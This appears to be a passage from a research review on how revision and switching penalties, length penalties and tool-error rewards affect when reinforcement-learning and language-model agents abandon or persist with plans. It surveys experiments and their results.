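Tewari calls the last case "stability lock-in". This policy is right if changing the plan really does burden other people as much as the penalty implies. If the penalty exists only in the training reward, an agent that learns this policy will patch a wholly broken plan when its user would be better off with a new one. A high penalty can also make an agent abandon its goal. With W = 30 and a stability penalty of 0.4, replanning is worth 27.4 and is never the best choice. The agent does best to repair the plan until about two thirds of it is damaged, and then give up.

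The plan's structure affects how soon the agent reaches these thresholds. If 30 actions form a single chain and one breaks at random, the agent must re-examine 15.5 of them on average, or 52% of the plan. With three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5 actions, or 18%. With no stability penalty, the agent should replan after average damage to the single chain but repair the plan after average damage to the three chains.

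The stability penalty applies to each changed action, while the flat penalty c is the same for any revision. Because c applies equally to repair and replanning, it doesn't affect the agent's choice between them. It does make both less attractive relative to abandoning the goal or continuing with the current plan.

Tewari's model also gives a reason for some revision penalties. If making a new plan takes almost no effort and σ is zero, the best policy is to replan after nearly every disturbance. Language models are making planning easier, so Tewari recommends a penalty for changing a plan that matches the actual burden on other people and agents.

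### Staying with a plan the agent would not choose afresh

Repeated small disruptions can make a plan fit the world less well while leaving it usable. In the second part of Tewari's model, the penalty for this mismatch rises as the mismatch grows, and every revision carries a minimum penalty. The best policy is then to tolerate a small mismatch. Under a further condition on how the penalties grow, the best policy is also to revise once the mismatch passes a threshold. Tewari calls this commitment hysteresis. Until the mismatch passes the threshold, the agent follows a plan it would not choose if it were starting again.

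The same thing happens in the chest game. With a penalty of 0.3, an agent using the key switches to the hammer when its belief that the lock has changed rises above 0.61. An agent using the hammer goes back to the key only when that belief falls below (0.8 − 0.3)/1.8, or 0.28. Between 0.28 and 0.61, each agent keeps the tool it already has, so two agents with the same belief about the lock can act differently. By this report's test, keeping the tool is escalation only if the penalty is larger than the user's actual loss from switching, even though it may look like irrational attachment to an observer.

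Tewari assumes that each repair since the last fresh plan adds to the cost of running the current plan, and calls this accumulated cost patch debt. If patch debt can exceed the extra cost of a fresh plan, the agent should eventually rebuild. A higher stability price raises that extra cost, which makes the condition harder to meet. If patch debt never grows large enough, patching forever can be the best policy. The assumption that repairs add to running costs fails when a repair tidies up the plan as well as fixing it.

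Penalties can also affect how much an agent investigates. Tewari shows that measuring the damage is useful only if the result could change the decision. Suppose the agent in the chest game could inspect the lock after two failures and learn for certain whether it has changed. Without a penalty, the inspection raises the agent's expected reward by 0.35. With a penalty of 0.3, the gain rises slightly to 0.40 because the choice between tools is closer. The gain falls to 0.11 with a penalty of 0.8 and to zero with a penalty of 1. A severe penalty therefore removes the reward for finding out what went wrong, and an agent trained with one might stop checking.

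### Telling a penalty from a sunk-cost effect

None of these thresholds depends on how much the agent has already spent. A flat penalty makes the agent equally reluctant to switch after two minutes of work and after two hours, provided that the evidence and the remaining options are the same. In a sunk-cost effect, the reluctance grows with the spending. Both can be written into one rule for an agent that chooses with some randomness:

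log-odds of switching = (A − C − c − λS) / T.

S is the amount already spent, λ measures how strongly past spending affects the choice, and T measures the randomness. A flat penalty raises c and leaves λ at zero, whereas a sunk-cost effect means λ is greater than zero. An experimenter has to vary S while holding A and C fixed to separate the two effects.

Counting failures in the chest game can't separate the effect of time already spent from the effect of evidence that the lock has changed, because each failure adds to both. The experimenter could instead give every agent two failures and vary how long they take. The instructions should say that the next attempt will take one minute with either tool, because an agent whose earlier attempts were slow might otherwise reasonably expect the next one to be slow too.

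In *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) applied this logic to mice and rats waiting for food and to people waiting for videos. When the time left in an accepted wait was the same, subjects were less likely to quit if they had already waited longer. With 10 seconds left, for example, a subject would be less likely to quit a 25-second wait than a 15-second one. The effect appeared mainly when the remaining wait was longer than the subject would normally accept, although one of the three human datasets did not clearly show that pattern.

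In *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (2022), Ott, Masset and colleagues argued that such data can mislead. A subject that accepts a 25-second wait probably wants the reward more on that occasion than one that accepts a 15-second wait, so the two groups differed before the waiting began. Redish and colleagues replied with a simulation in which subjects accepted every offer. This reduced the difference between the groups, but the apparent sunk-cost effect in Ott and colleagues' model remained just as strong, so Redish and colleagues concluded that other features of that model produced it.

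Researchers can avoid this problem with language models by giving copies of the same model different histories. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) wrote ten steps of past searching into an agent's transcript. In one version the searches followed a dead end, and in the other they found unrelated documents. The two versions had the same structure and nearly the same length. Eight of nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the unrelated searches. The drop was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points for seven of them. The eighth, Qwen3-Next, switched in 87% of cases after the unrelated searches and 23.5% after the dead end.

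These results show that the content of past work can hinder an agent, but they don't isolate the effect of the amount of work already done, because both histories contained the same amount. The dead-end history also contained names and leads to follow, and the prompt included an instruction to continue from where the agent had left off, which in that version was the dead end. Describing the work as another assistant's made no detectable difference.

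Written scenarios that include or omit a prior investment come closer to isolating the effect of past spending. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that the prior investment had essentially no effect on gpt-oss-120B's choices, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. But choices alone can miss a small effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses. In the original wording of the scenario, though, mentioning the earlier investment raised the average probability the model gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%. A good test should therefore record probabilities and use cases where the evidence is close to the switching threshold.

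To find out whether a revision penalty is responsible, researchers would run this test on two copies of the same model, one trained with the penalty and one without.

| Source of persistence | Effect of more past spending | Difference between the two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Flat revision penalty | None | The penalized copy switches less at every level of spending |
| Sunk-cost effect learned from human writing | Switching becomes less likely | None |
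| Penalty that grows with the work discarded | Switching becomes less likely | Only the penalized copy shows the effect |

The comparison between copies is necessary because some penalties would produce behavior that looks like a sunk-cost effect. If a reward deducts 0.01 for each completed step the agent discards, an agent that would discard forty steps needs an advantage of 0.4 before it switches, and one that would discard eighty needs 0.8. A flat penalty could also produce this behavior if the model learns a broader habit than the reward requires, such as treating a long record of work on one method as a reason to continue. Researchers can't rule that out by arithmetic, so they would have to measure it.

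## Training experiments on how readily agents switch

The experiments that penalize switching most directly use small agents that play simple games, not language models. With language-model agents, researchers have mostly penalized persistence, such as staying with one subgoal or repeating a failed action. Other experiments reward only success and measure how switching changes.

### Penalizing switches

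In reinforcement learning, an option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as walking to a door. It has a set of situations in which the agent may start it, a policy for acting while it runs, and a termination function, which gives the probability of ending it in each situation. When an option ends, a higher-level policy picks the next one, which may be the same one. An option is a method the agent can use, and its termination function determines how readily the agent gives it up.

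A training method called option-critic learns all of these parts from the reward, but it tends to make the options useless. An agent that chooses afresh at every step can do any task at least as well as one that uses options, so keeping an option for long earns no extra reward. *Attention Option-Critic* describes some agents that use one option for everything and others that constantly end options and switch. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) traces the constant switching to the training rule, which compares the current option with the best one available. The current option can never be better than the best one, so training only raises the probability of ending it.

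Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, tackled this with a deliberation cost, a deduction of η from the reward each time an option ends. They reasoned that choosing an option takes computation, while following one already chosen takes very little. If an option has a 90% chance of continuing at each step, it lasts ten steps on average, and the cost comes to a tenth of η per step. Training then adjusts the termination function according to

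Q(s, o) − V(s) + η,

where Q(s, o) is the value of continuing with option o in situation s, and V(s) is the expected value of choosing again. If the sum is positive, training makes ending the option less likely. If it is negative, training makes ending more likely, which requires continuing to be worse than choosing again by more than η. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) describes η as the margin by which a new option must beat the current one. This is the same shift in the switching threshold as in the chest game, except that the agent learns it by trial and error.

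Unlike an ordinary revision penalty, the deliberation cost applies whenever an option ends, even if the agent then picks the same option again, so it discourages reconsidering as well as changing course.

Language-model agents also use resources when they reconsider. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) lists three drawbacks of planning: the tokens used to write the plan, the time the agent spends waiting, and the instability that comes from replanning too often, such as swinging back and forth between subgoals. It adds that a plan usually becomes less useful as the agent acts and the world changes, so the benefit of replanning grows with time and after surprises. A constant η can represent the token use reasonably well, but the agent still has to learn when the benefit of replanning exceeds η.

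Harb and colleagues tested the deliberation cost on Atari games. In Amidar, the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without the cost, agents learned to end their option at every step. With it, they kept an option along a stretch of path and ended it mainly at intersections, where they could turn. The cost also affected their scores:

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
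|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

All four games had their highest score at a cost of 0.02. At 0.03, the score fell by a third in Hero and by 44% in Asterix, and in Breakout it was lower than with no cost. These agents took into account only the cost of ending the current option. When the researchers made agents count the cost of future endings too, the scores varied erratically. In Asterix, for example, they were 700 at a cost of 0.010, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.030. The results have no error bars, and with swings this large the exact position of the peak is unreliable. The fall at 0.03 is consistent with agents starting to stay with options for too long, but slower learning could also explain it, since the experiments didn't test whether agents would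 stay with a failing option.

### A penalty that depends on the alternatives

The effect of a fixed cost depends on how large it is compared with the other rewards, as Harb and colleagues point out, so a developer has to tune it for each task. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replaced it with a penalty based on how much the agent would lose by switching:

penalty = max(0, value of the current option − value of the best other option).

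If the current option is worth 0.8 and the best alternative 0.5, the penalty for switching is 0.3. If the alternative is worth 0.9, the penalty is zero. An agent with accurate values would therefore be penalized only for mistaken switches. SmartSwitch similarly blocks switches away from promising ideas and allows the rest.

The researchers trained this penalty separately to match the gap between the estimated values. If the agent had learned it by maximizing its reward, it would have set the penalty to zero, because a penalty can only subtract from the reward.

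In their main test, Pinball, the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. The researchers moved the goal after 250 training episodes, then trained the agent for another 250. They compared their method with a fixed penalty and with an earlier method whose penalty shrinks the longer an option lasts. They trained ten copies of each agent from different random starting points, and the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across these runs. The discount factor determines how much the agent values later rewards.

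| Penalty for ending an option | Success before the goal moved | First ten episodes after | All 250 episodes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.02, discount 0.99 | 82.6% | 18.0 ± 24.4% | 73.9% |
| Fixed at 0.02, discount 0.999 | 92.6% | 18.0 ± 38.2% | 87.8% |
| Shrinks with the option's duration | 95.3% | 15.0 ± 26.8% | 89.3% |
| Based on the value gap | 99.2% | 52.0 ± 27.4% | 96.8% |

Just after the move, the value-gap agents succeeded in 52% of episodes, compared with 18% for the fixed-cost agents with the same discount. All of the fixed-cost agents' successes came from two of their ten runs. One run succeeded in all ten episodes, another in eight, and the other eight runs in none. These results can be deduced because each run's success rate over ten episodes must be a multiple of 10%, and only one set of ten such rates fits the reported average and spread. The 34-point difference between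 the two kinds of agent is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be considerably smaller or larger.

It is less clear that the fixed penalty caused the slow adaptation. Reaching the goal earned 10,000 points, pushing the ball lost 5 and doing nothing lost 1. Unless the software rescaled these rewards, a penalty of 0.02 was negligible, and the agents must have failed for some other reason. A comparison agent without a penalty could have settled this, but the Pinball experiment had none. The agents also kept learning during the ten episodes, so the result measures how fast they relearned the task as well as how readily they gave up an old behaviour. The value-gap agents had also learned the original task better. When the researchers moved the obstacles instead of the goal, the value-gap agents succeeded in all of the first ten episodes, while the fixed-cost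 agents with the same discount succeeded in 87%.

Ammoura and colleagues found clearer evidence of too much persistence in a simpler task called Four Rooms, in which an agent walks through doorways to a goal. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and then tested it.

| Penalty for ending an option | Steps to the goal | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 1.7 |
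| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Shrinks with the option's duration | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 27.3 |
| Based on the value gap | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 3.0 |

Agents trained with the duration-based penalty kept each option for about 18 times as long as agents trained without a penalty, and they took 2.6 times as many steps to reach the goal. That difference is too large to be chance variation between runs. The fixed penalties made agents keep options slightly longer, but their effect on the number of steps was too small to distinguish from chance. Every agent reached the goal in every test episode, so the success rate alone would not have shown the extra steps.

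The duration-based penalty is largest for a new option and shrinks as the option continues, which is the reverse of a sunk-cost effect. Agents trained with it were still the most persistent, probably because they could avoid most of the penalty by staying with each option for a long time. How long an agent stays with a method is therefore weak evidence of why it stayed.

If an agent wrongly rates its current option as the best, the value-gap penalty makes that option harder to leave. Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that outdated estimates can have this effect for a while after the world changes. *When Do Options Help?* proves that relying on such estimates can lead to large losses even without a penalty. It considers agents that rate little-tried options optimistically when choosing. In the worst case, an agent that ends an option only when its own value estimates no longer favour it accumulates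 losses in proportion to the length of training. For an agent that chooses again at every step, losses grow only slightly faster than the square root of that length, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Optimism about little-tried options helps only when the agent makes a choice, so an agent that stays with its current option may never discover that another option is better.

### Penalizing staying and repeating

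In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of options to language-model agents. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cooling a cup and putting it in a cabinet. On each turn, the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then its current subgoal, then an action. After KEEP, it copies the previous subgoal, and after SWITCH, it writes a new one.

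The model earned 10 points for completing the task and lost a small amount for every turn on which it wrote KEEP. The researchers added this deduction to stop it from committing to a single subgoal for an entire episode. For any one decision, the deduction has the opposite effect to a revision penalty. If it is 0.3, the reward favours switching even when the new subgoal is worth up to 0.3 less.

| Deduction for each KEEP | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
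|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 76.6% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

Even the smallest penalty raised success by 14 points. PPO, a standard training method, reached 81.3% with the same prompt and no penalty, so HiPER's advantage over it seems to depend on the penalty. Peng and colleagues credit the agent's planning behaviour to rewards for the outcome alone, but the reward also included this penalty. The decline in success above 0.3 would make sense if the agent had begun to abandon useful subgoals. But the decline is only 3.5 points, and the paper reports a spread only for the 0.3 setting (1.4 points across three runs), so the exact best value is uncertain.

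These results don't show that the penalty made the agent quicker to leave failing methods. In one transcript, the agent keeps the subgoal "find and cool a cup" while it searches three countertops, and switches once it has picked up the cup. It switched because it had made progress, and an agent that does this more readily is not necessarily better at abandoning a method that isn't working. The deduction also rewards speed, because at the 0.3 setting an agent that keeps subgoals for 10 turns loses 3 points and one that keeps them for 30 turns loses 9. The success rates don't separate this pressure to finish quickly from the pressure to change subgoals. An agent could avoid the deduction by rewording its subgoal every turn, but during training the switching rate rose at first and then settled, with the agent keeping subgoals for several turns.

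Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalized repetition more directly. They deducted points whenever an action produced an observation the agent had already received in that episode. Because every impossible action in ALFWorld produces the message "Nothing happens," the agent lost points for each one after the first in an episode.

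Two copies of the same small model were trained with identical settings, except that only one had the penalty. After 100 training steps, both were tested on the same 128 episodes in rooms like those used in training and on another 128 in new rooms.

| | Familiar rooms: no penalty → penalty | New rooms: no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% → 57.8% | 34.4% → 52.3% |
| Steps that repeated an observation | 59.3% → 37.0% | 61.8% → 36.6% |
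| Impossible actions after the first, per episode | 9.9 → 4.7 | 10.1 → 5.1 |
| Impossible actions followed by a possible one | 47.2% → 59.9% | 50.8% → 64.2% |

In one of the new rooms, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. Both copies picked up the mug. The copy trained without the penalty then kept trying to go to where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps produced "Nothing happens." The penalized copy took the mug to the fridge, cooled it and finished in eight steps.

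This experiment is close to the one needed to test a revision penalty, but its penalty works in the opposite direction. It is good evidence that a small penalty can change how a language-model agent responds to failure, and that the change carries over to rooms the agent hasn't seen. However, each copy had only one training run, and reinforcement-learning results often vary from run to run.

The size of the penalty mattered here too. Dupty and colleagues set it at one fortieth of the reward for success. A penalty of one hundredth of the reward had no visible benefit, and a penalty of one tenth made training unstable.

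The penalty also discourages some useful changes of course. An agent that tries three different impossible actions loses points for the second and third, even though each attempt is new. An agent also loses points for returning to a place where nothing has changed. With the penalty, the share of moves that returned to a visited location fell from 68.6% to 41.3% in familiar rooms. Most of the avoided returns were probably wasteful, since success rose. But in a task where an agent must go back before it can try another route, the same deduction would penalize changing course.

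The penalized copy attempted fewer impossible actions, but in familiar rooms 55.4% of those it attempted still exactly repeated an earlier failure, compared with 62.5% for the copy without the penalty. After 300 training steps, the researchers also compared their agent with one trained without the penalty by another method, GiGPO. Across the 128 episodes in new rooms, their agent exactly repeated a failed action 19 times and the GiGPO agent 31 times. But the GiGPO agent followed an impossible action with a possible one 78.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for their agent. Because these two agents differed in more than the penalty, the first comparison is better evidence of the penalty's effect.

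### Rewarding only success

An outcome reward contains no penalty for switching or staying, but it might still make an agent stubborn, because the familiar method usually works and so earns most of the rewards. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested this with the chest game. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a scripted player. After each failure, this player switched tools with a probability equal to its belief that the lock had changed. They then trained the models further using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

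The game has nine rules of this kind, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. The researchers varied how often a rule changes. The table shows the probability that a model would switch, before and after reinforcement learning.

| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Before | After | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 22% | 10% | Stay |
| 5% | 2 | 56% | 77% | Switch |
| 30% | 1 | 67% | 84% | Switch |

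Before reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as the scripted player did. Afterwards, they switched less often when staying was better and more often when switching was better. On problems held out from training, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy. Training on an outcome reward therefore didn't make these models more stubborn in general.

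That result depended on the models already switching fairly often. In another set of experiments, the researchers mixed in games by a second scripted player, who switched only after the key had failed four times. That was too late to matter in reinforcement learning, where the step limit allowed at most three failures before the last attempt. By changing the mix, the researchers controlled how often a model saw a player switch after two failures, when switching was already the better choice.

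When this switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the training games, 21 of 30 runs learned to make it. Fewer runs learned it as it became rarer. At roughly 1 in 115, 10 of 30 did, and at 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 did. In those 90 runs, reinforcement learning also cut the small probability the model originally gave to switching by a quarter to a half. The model almost never tried the hammer, so it almost never earned a reward for using it, while it kept earning rewards for using the key in ordinary games.

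### Why rare switches disappear

The training method scores each attempt against the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. A group can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches in time and succeeds. For a group of N attempts, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − q)^N,

where q is the probability that a single attempt does so. Adding these probabilities over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate before reinforcement learning began.

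The expected number of successful groups predicted well which runs would learn to switch. The chance was about 10% with 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. The normal budget was 102,400 attempts, or 25,600 groups of four, of which about 1,280 face a changed lock if the rule changes 5% of the time. If the agent switches in time and succeeds in 1 of every 100 attempts at a changed lock, the expected number of successful groups is about 50, and the fitted curve gives the run a 69% chance of learning to switch. If it does so in only 1 of every 1,000, the expected number is about five and the chance is 4%.

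The calculation also explains why large groups did worse on the same number of attempts. With groups of 256, there are only 400 groups, about 20 of which have a changed lock. Even if all of these contained a success, the total would fall short of 35. The model learned to switch in only 1 of 10 such runs, compared with 9 of 10 with groups of four. Showing it the same 400 problems eight times each raised the large-group result to 10 of 10.

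Agents could also learn rare switches with more training. At a rate of 1 in 232, every run failed on the normal training budget, but 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four or eight times that budget, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. By the same calculation, a switch ten times rarer would require about 40 times the normal budget for half of the runs to succeed.

In most of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch on either none of the nine rules (138 runs) or all nine (53 runs). In the other 19, it learned to switch on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one rule during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one failed. If willingness to switch can generalize across rules, unwillingness might too, although the experiments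 didn't include a revision penalty.

These were very small models, with at most 85 million parameters, in a simple artificial world, and the figure of 35 is specific to that setting. With a lower learning rate, for instance, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. The researchers also examined OLMo-3-7B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. After one failure, its final version switched 95% of the time when it had weak expectations about a rule and 74% of the time when it had strong ones. They couldn't repeat the reinforcement-learning experiment on it because it didn't play whole games reliably enough.

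### Could a penalty have effects after its removal?

The chest experiments suggest how a revision penalty could have lasting effects, though none of these studies tested this inference. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a strong penalty on switching, then removes the penalty and continues training with a reward for success alone. If the first stage has made switching rare enough, the second stage will include few successful switches for the reward to reinforce, and the outcome reward could make switching rarer still.

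The scripted player who waits for four failures behaves much like a heavily penalized agent. In the chest game, an agent with one attempt left and a penalty of 0.8 for switching also does best to wait for the fourth failure. None of the models that saw the scripted player in 99% of their games recovered on the normal budget. A milder penalty of 0.3 would probably do less lasting damage, because it delays the switch only until the third failure. The agent would still sometimes switch in time, succeed and earn a reward that later training could build on. Imitation training that lowers backtracking could make switching just as rare without any explicit penalty.

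The effect also may not last. The models in the chest experiments learned to switch late by imitating examples, and a habit learned from a penalty may be easier to reverse. When the researchers continued training 30 of the unsuccessful runs for much longer, 21 learned to switch, compared with 9 of 10 runs that started from the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. Before relying on a second stage of training to undo a penalty's effect, a developer could measure how often the agent still switches after a failure and then succeeds.

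## Training that discourages revision without naming it

Few developers directly penalize a language model for changing its plan, but several common training signals can have a similar effect. A developer may reward short answers or error-free tool use, have the model imitate successful examples, or let a grader score its work. Each can lower the model's score when it changes course or leave such changes out of its training data.

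### Length penalties

Reasoning models often write long, repetitive reasoning even for trivial questions, which wastes computing and keeps users waiting. Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, survey dozens of methods for shortening it. One is a length penalty, a deduction from the reward for each additional token. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write a common version as

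R = 1 − γ × length for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose γ is 0.05 per thousand tokens. One attempt happens to start with the right method, answers in 4,000 tokens and scores 0.8. Another starts with the wrong method, switches after 4,000 tokens, solves the problem in 4,000 more and scores 0.6. The second attempt had to switch to solve the problem, but its score is below the average of 0.7, so training makes its steps less likely, including the decision to switch. If a third attempt fails and scores zero, the average drops to 0.47 and training makes the second attempt's steps more likely instead. The pressure against switching is therefore greatest on problems that the model usually solves.

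The formula also changes the switching threshold. Suppose the model has written L thousand tokens. Continuing takes m thousand more and succeeds with probability p, while switching takes n thousand more and succeeds with probability q. Switching earns more when

q / p > (1 − γ(L + m)) / (1 − γ(L + n)).

If m is 1 and n is 5, the best policy switches at the start of the answer only if switching is more than 1.27 times as likely to succeed as continuing. After 10,000 tokens, it must be more than 1.8 times as likely. The tokens already written are a sunk cost, yet they raise the ratio needed to switch because the formula penalizes length only in correct answers. If it also penalized length in wrong answers, the model should switch whenever q − p is above γ(n − m), or 0.2, however much it had already written. That rule suits a user who pays for every token. Penalizing only correct answers makes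 a model more persistent than such a user would want, although the length-penalty experiments below didn't test for this effect.

### Self-correction before and after

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Leash*, counted instances of self-correction during training with a length penalty. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a deduction for exceeding a target length. The deduction increases when answers are too long on average and decreases when they are short enough. The reward can't fall below −1, so wrong answers are not penalized further for being long.

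During training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer to competition problems shrank from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Words such as "recheck", "reconsider" and "wait" fell from 9.4 per answer to 3.7, but their rate per thousand tokens barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.60. The penalty seems to have cut self-correction roughly in proportion to the rest of the answer.

The small model's accuracy rose slightly, from 33.1% to 33.9%. A stronger 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 75.5% to 74.6% with a target of 12,000 tokens, and to 70.1% with a target of 8,000. Some of the reasoning that the tighter target removed was evidently useful, but the researchers didn't report how much of it was self-correction.

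Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, aimed at self-correction more directly. Another model finds the sentence where an answer first reaches the correct result. Software then counts signs of rechecking or of starting another approach after that point. If it finds K of them, it multiplies the learning signal for that stretch of text by

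1 − 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.5K)).

With five such signs, the multiplier is 0.54, so training still reinforces the rechecking in a successful answer, but only about half as strongly as the reasoning before it. The researchers combined this with a length penalty and tested each part on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average accuracy | Tokens per answer | Rechecking steps after the correct result |
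|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 71.1% | 4,656 | 3.5 |
| Length penalty only | 68.9% | 4,944 | 4.8 |
| Weaker signal for rechecking only | 70.3% | 5,174 | 3.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 71.3% with 7,263 tokens and about twice as much rechecking as the combined method. The combined method scored two to three points lower on the hardest two of the four tests. It reduces the signal only after a correct result, so in principle it doesn't discourage useful changes of course. But on a new problem, nothing marks when the model has reached the correct result, so it may learn to recheck less in general. The researchers didn't count rechecking before the first correct result.

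*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) comes closer to an explicit revision penalty. Its method deducts reward for words that signal reflection, by an amount that depends on the problem's complexity, and adds a length penalty. The paper reports shorter answers with equal or better accuracy. Part of its motivation is that wrong answers contain more reflection than right ones. Problem difficulty could explain this difference, as with the switches between thoughts discussed earlier.

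Length penalties also don't reliably stop a model from going on too long. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded the model Qwen3-4B for short answers, whether right or wrong. Its answers shortened at first without becoming less accurate, but later grew again, mainly because the wrong ones got longer. In *Re²* (2026), models trained without a length penalty corrected themselves and switched strategies more as training went on, yet many of their wrong answers were long because the model kept patching a flawed beginning instead of abandoning it.

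### Sparing hard problems

Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard problems, which need long answers, and too lenient on easy ones. Their alternative compares each correct answer's length only with other correct answers to the same problem, then multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that succeeded. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the penalty is an eighth of its full strength. They tested both penalties on two small models, using grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and competition math problems (AIME 2025).

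| Model and penalty | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, none | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, fixed | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, scaled | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, none | 87.2% | 1,424 | 30.8% | 7,994 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, fixed | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, scaled | 86.9% | 672 | 29.8% | 6,109 |

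The scaled penalty clearly did better, but for an unexpected reason. The fixed penalty lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on the easy problems and by only two or three on the hard ones. On the easy problems it removed about 80% of the text, probably including steps and checks the models needed. The model with a fixed penalty was also trained with a different algorithm from the model with no penalty, which may account for part of the gap.

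Another design uses the answer's own length as a sign of difficulty. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, give a correct answer a reward of

1 + α / length^γ.

With α = 4 and γ = 0.5, going from 300 tokens to 600 lowers the reward by 0.07, but going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by less than 0.01. A detour late in a long answer therefore barely changes the reward, the reverse of what happens under a fixed deduction per token. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way used 87% fewer tokens on grade-school problems, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. On AIME 2024 it used 29% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 54.7% to 55.7%. Neither this study nor Peng and colleagues' main results include counts of changes of course, so better accuracy on hard problems is only indirect evidence that these designs preserve them.

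### Penalties on failed tool calls

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested whether leaving failed actions and error messages in an agent's transcript harms its performance in ALFWorld, the household simulation. They inserted failed actions into the agent's history without changing the room or the number of steps left. The success rate fell 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when they inserted neutral text of the same length.

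They therefore rewarded agents for avoiding errors. The score is the share of tool calls that run without an error:

validity = valid calls / all calls.

An attempt with no calls scores zero. The software compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task, separately for validity and task success, and trains on a weighted average of the two results. Success had half the weight in most settings and 83% in ALFWorld. The table compares this method with rewarding success alone.

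| Task and model size | Tasks completed | Runs with an error | Success in runs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with code, 4B | 50.4% → 54.7% | 41.4% → 34.6% | 22.7% → 33.3% |
| Mathematics with code, 8B | 55.1% → 58.4% | 38.4% → 28.5% | 26.2% → 53.6% |
| Reading charts, 4B | 44.3% → 49.3% | 7.1% → 3.8% | 19.4% → 10.7% |
| Reading charts, 8B | 49.2% → 52.9% | 12.6% → 2.2% | 18.4% → 20.9% |
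| ALFWorld, 4B | 17.8% → 24.3% | 84.2% → 64.1% | 12.3% → 31.8% |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 31.2% → 41.2% | 18.3% → 15.8% | 21.0% → 52.4% |

Agents completed more tasks in all six settings, and three repeats of the ALFWorld training gave similar results. The last column, the study's only measure of recovery, rose in five settings and fell in one. This is evidence against the idea that penalizing errors generally makes agents worse at dealing with them. But the measure is imperfect, because the two agents made errors in different runs, and an agent that avoids simple errors is left with a different mix of errors. The researchers didn't measure exploration, such as how many different methods an agent tried.

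Whether this reward discourages changing course depends on how the current method fails. If the method keeps producing error messages, as in one ALFWorld run where the agent repeated an impossible action, the reward favours doing something else. If it runs without errors but achieves nothing, like a search that returns irrelevant pages, each useless call still counts as valid, while trying an unfamiliar tool risks an error and a lower score. When every attempt at a task fails, their scores differ only in validity, so training favours the attempts that failed without errors.

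The results for the smaller ALFWorld model hint that this happened. The published percentages imply that error-free failures rose from about 8% of all runs to 32%, while error-free successes fell from about 7% to 4%. All of the improvement came from runs with at least one error. The larger model showed no such shift, with error-free failures at 54% of runs before and 51% after. An agent that fails without errors might be repeating safe actions or trying sensible new ones, and only the transcripts could show which.

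### Learning from successful examples

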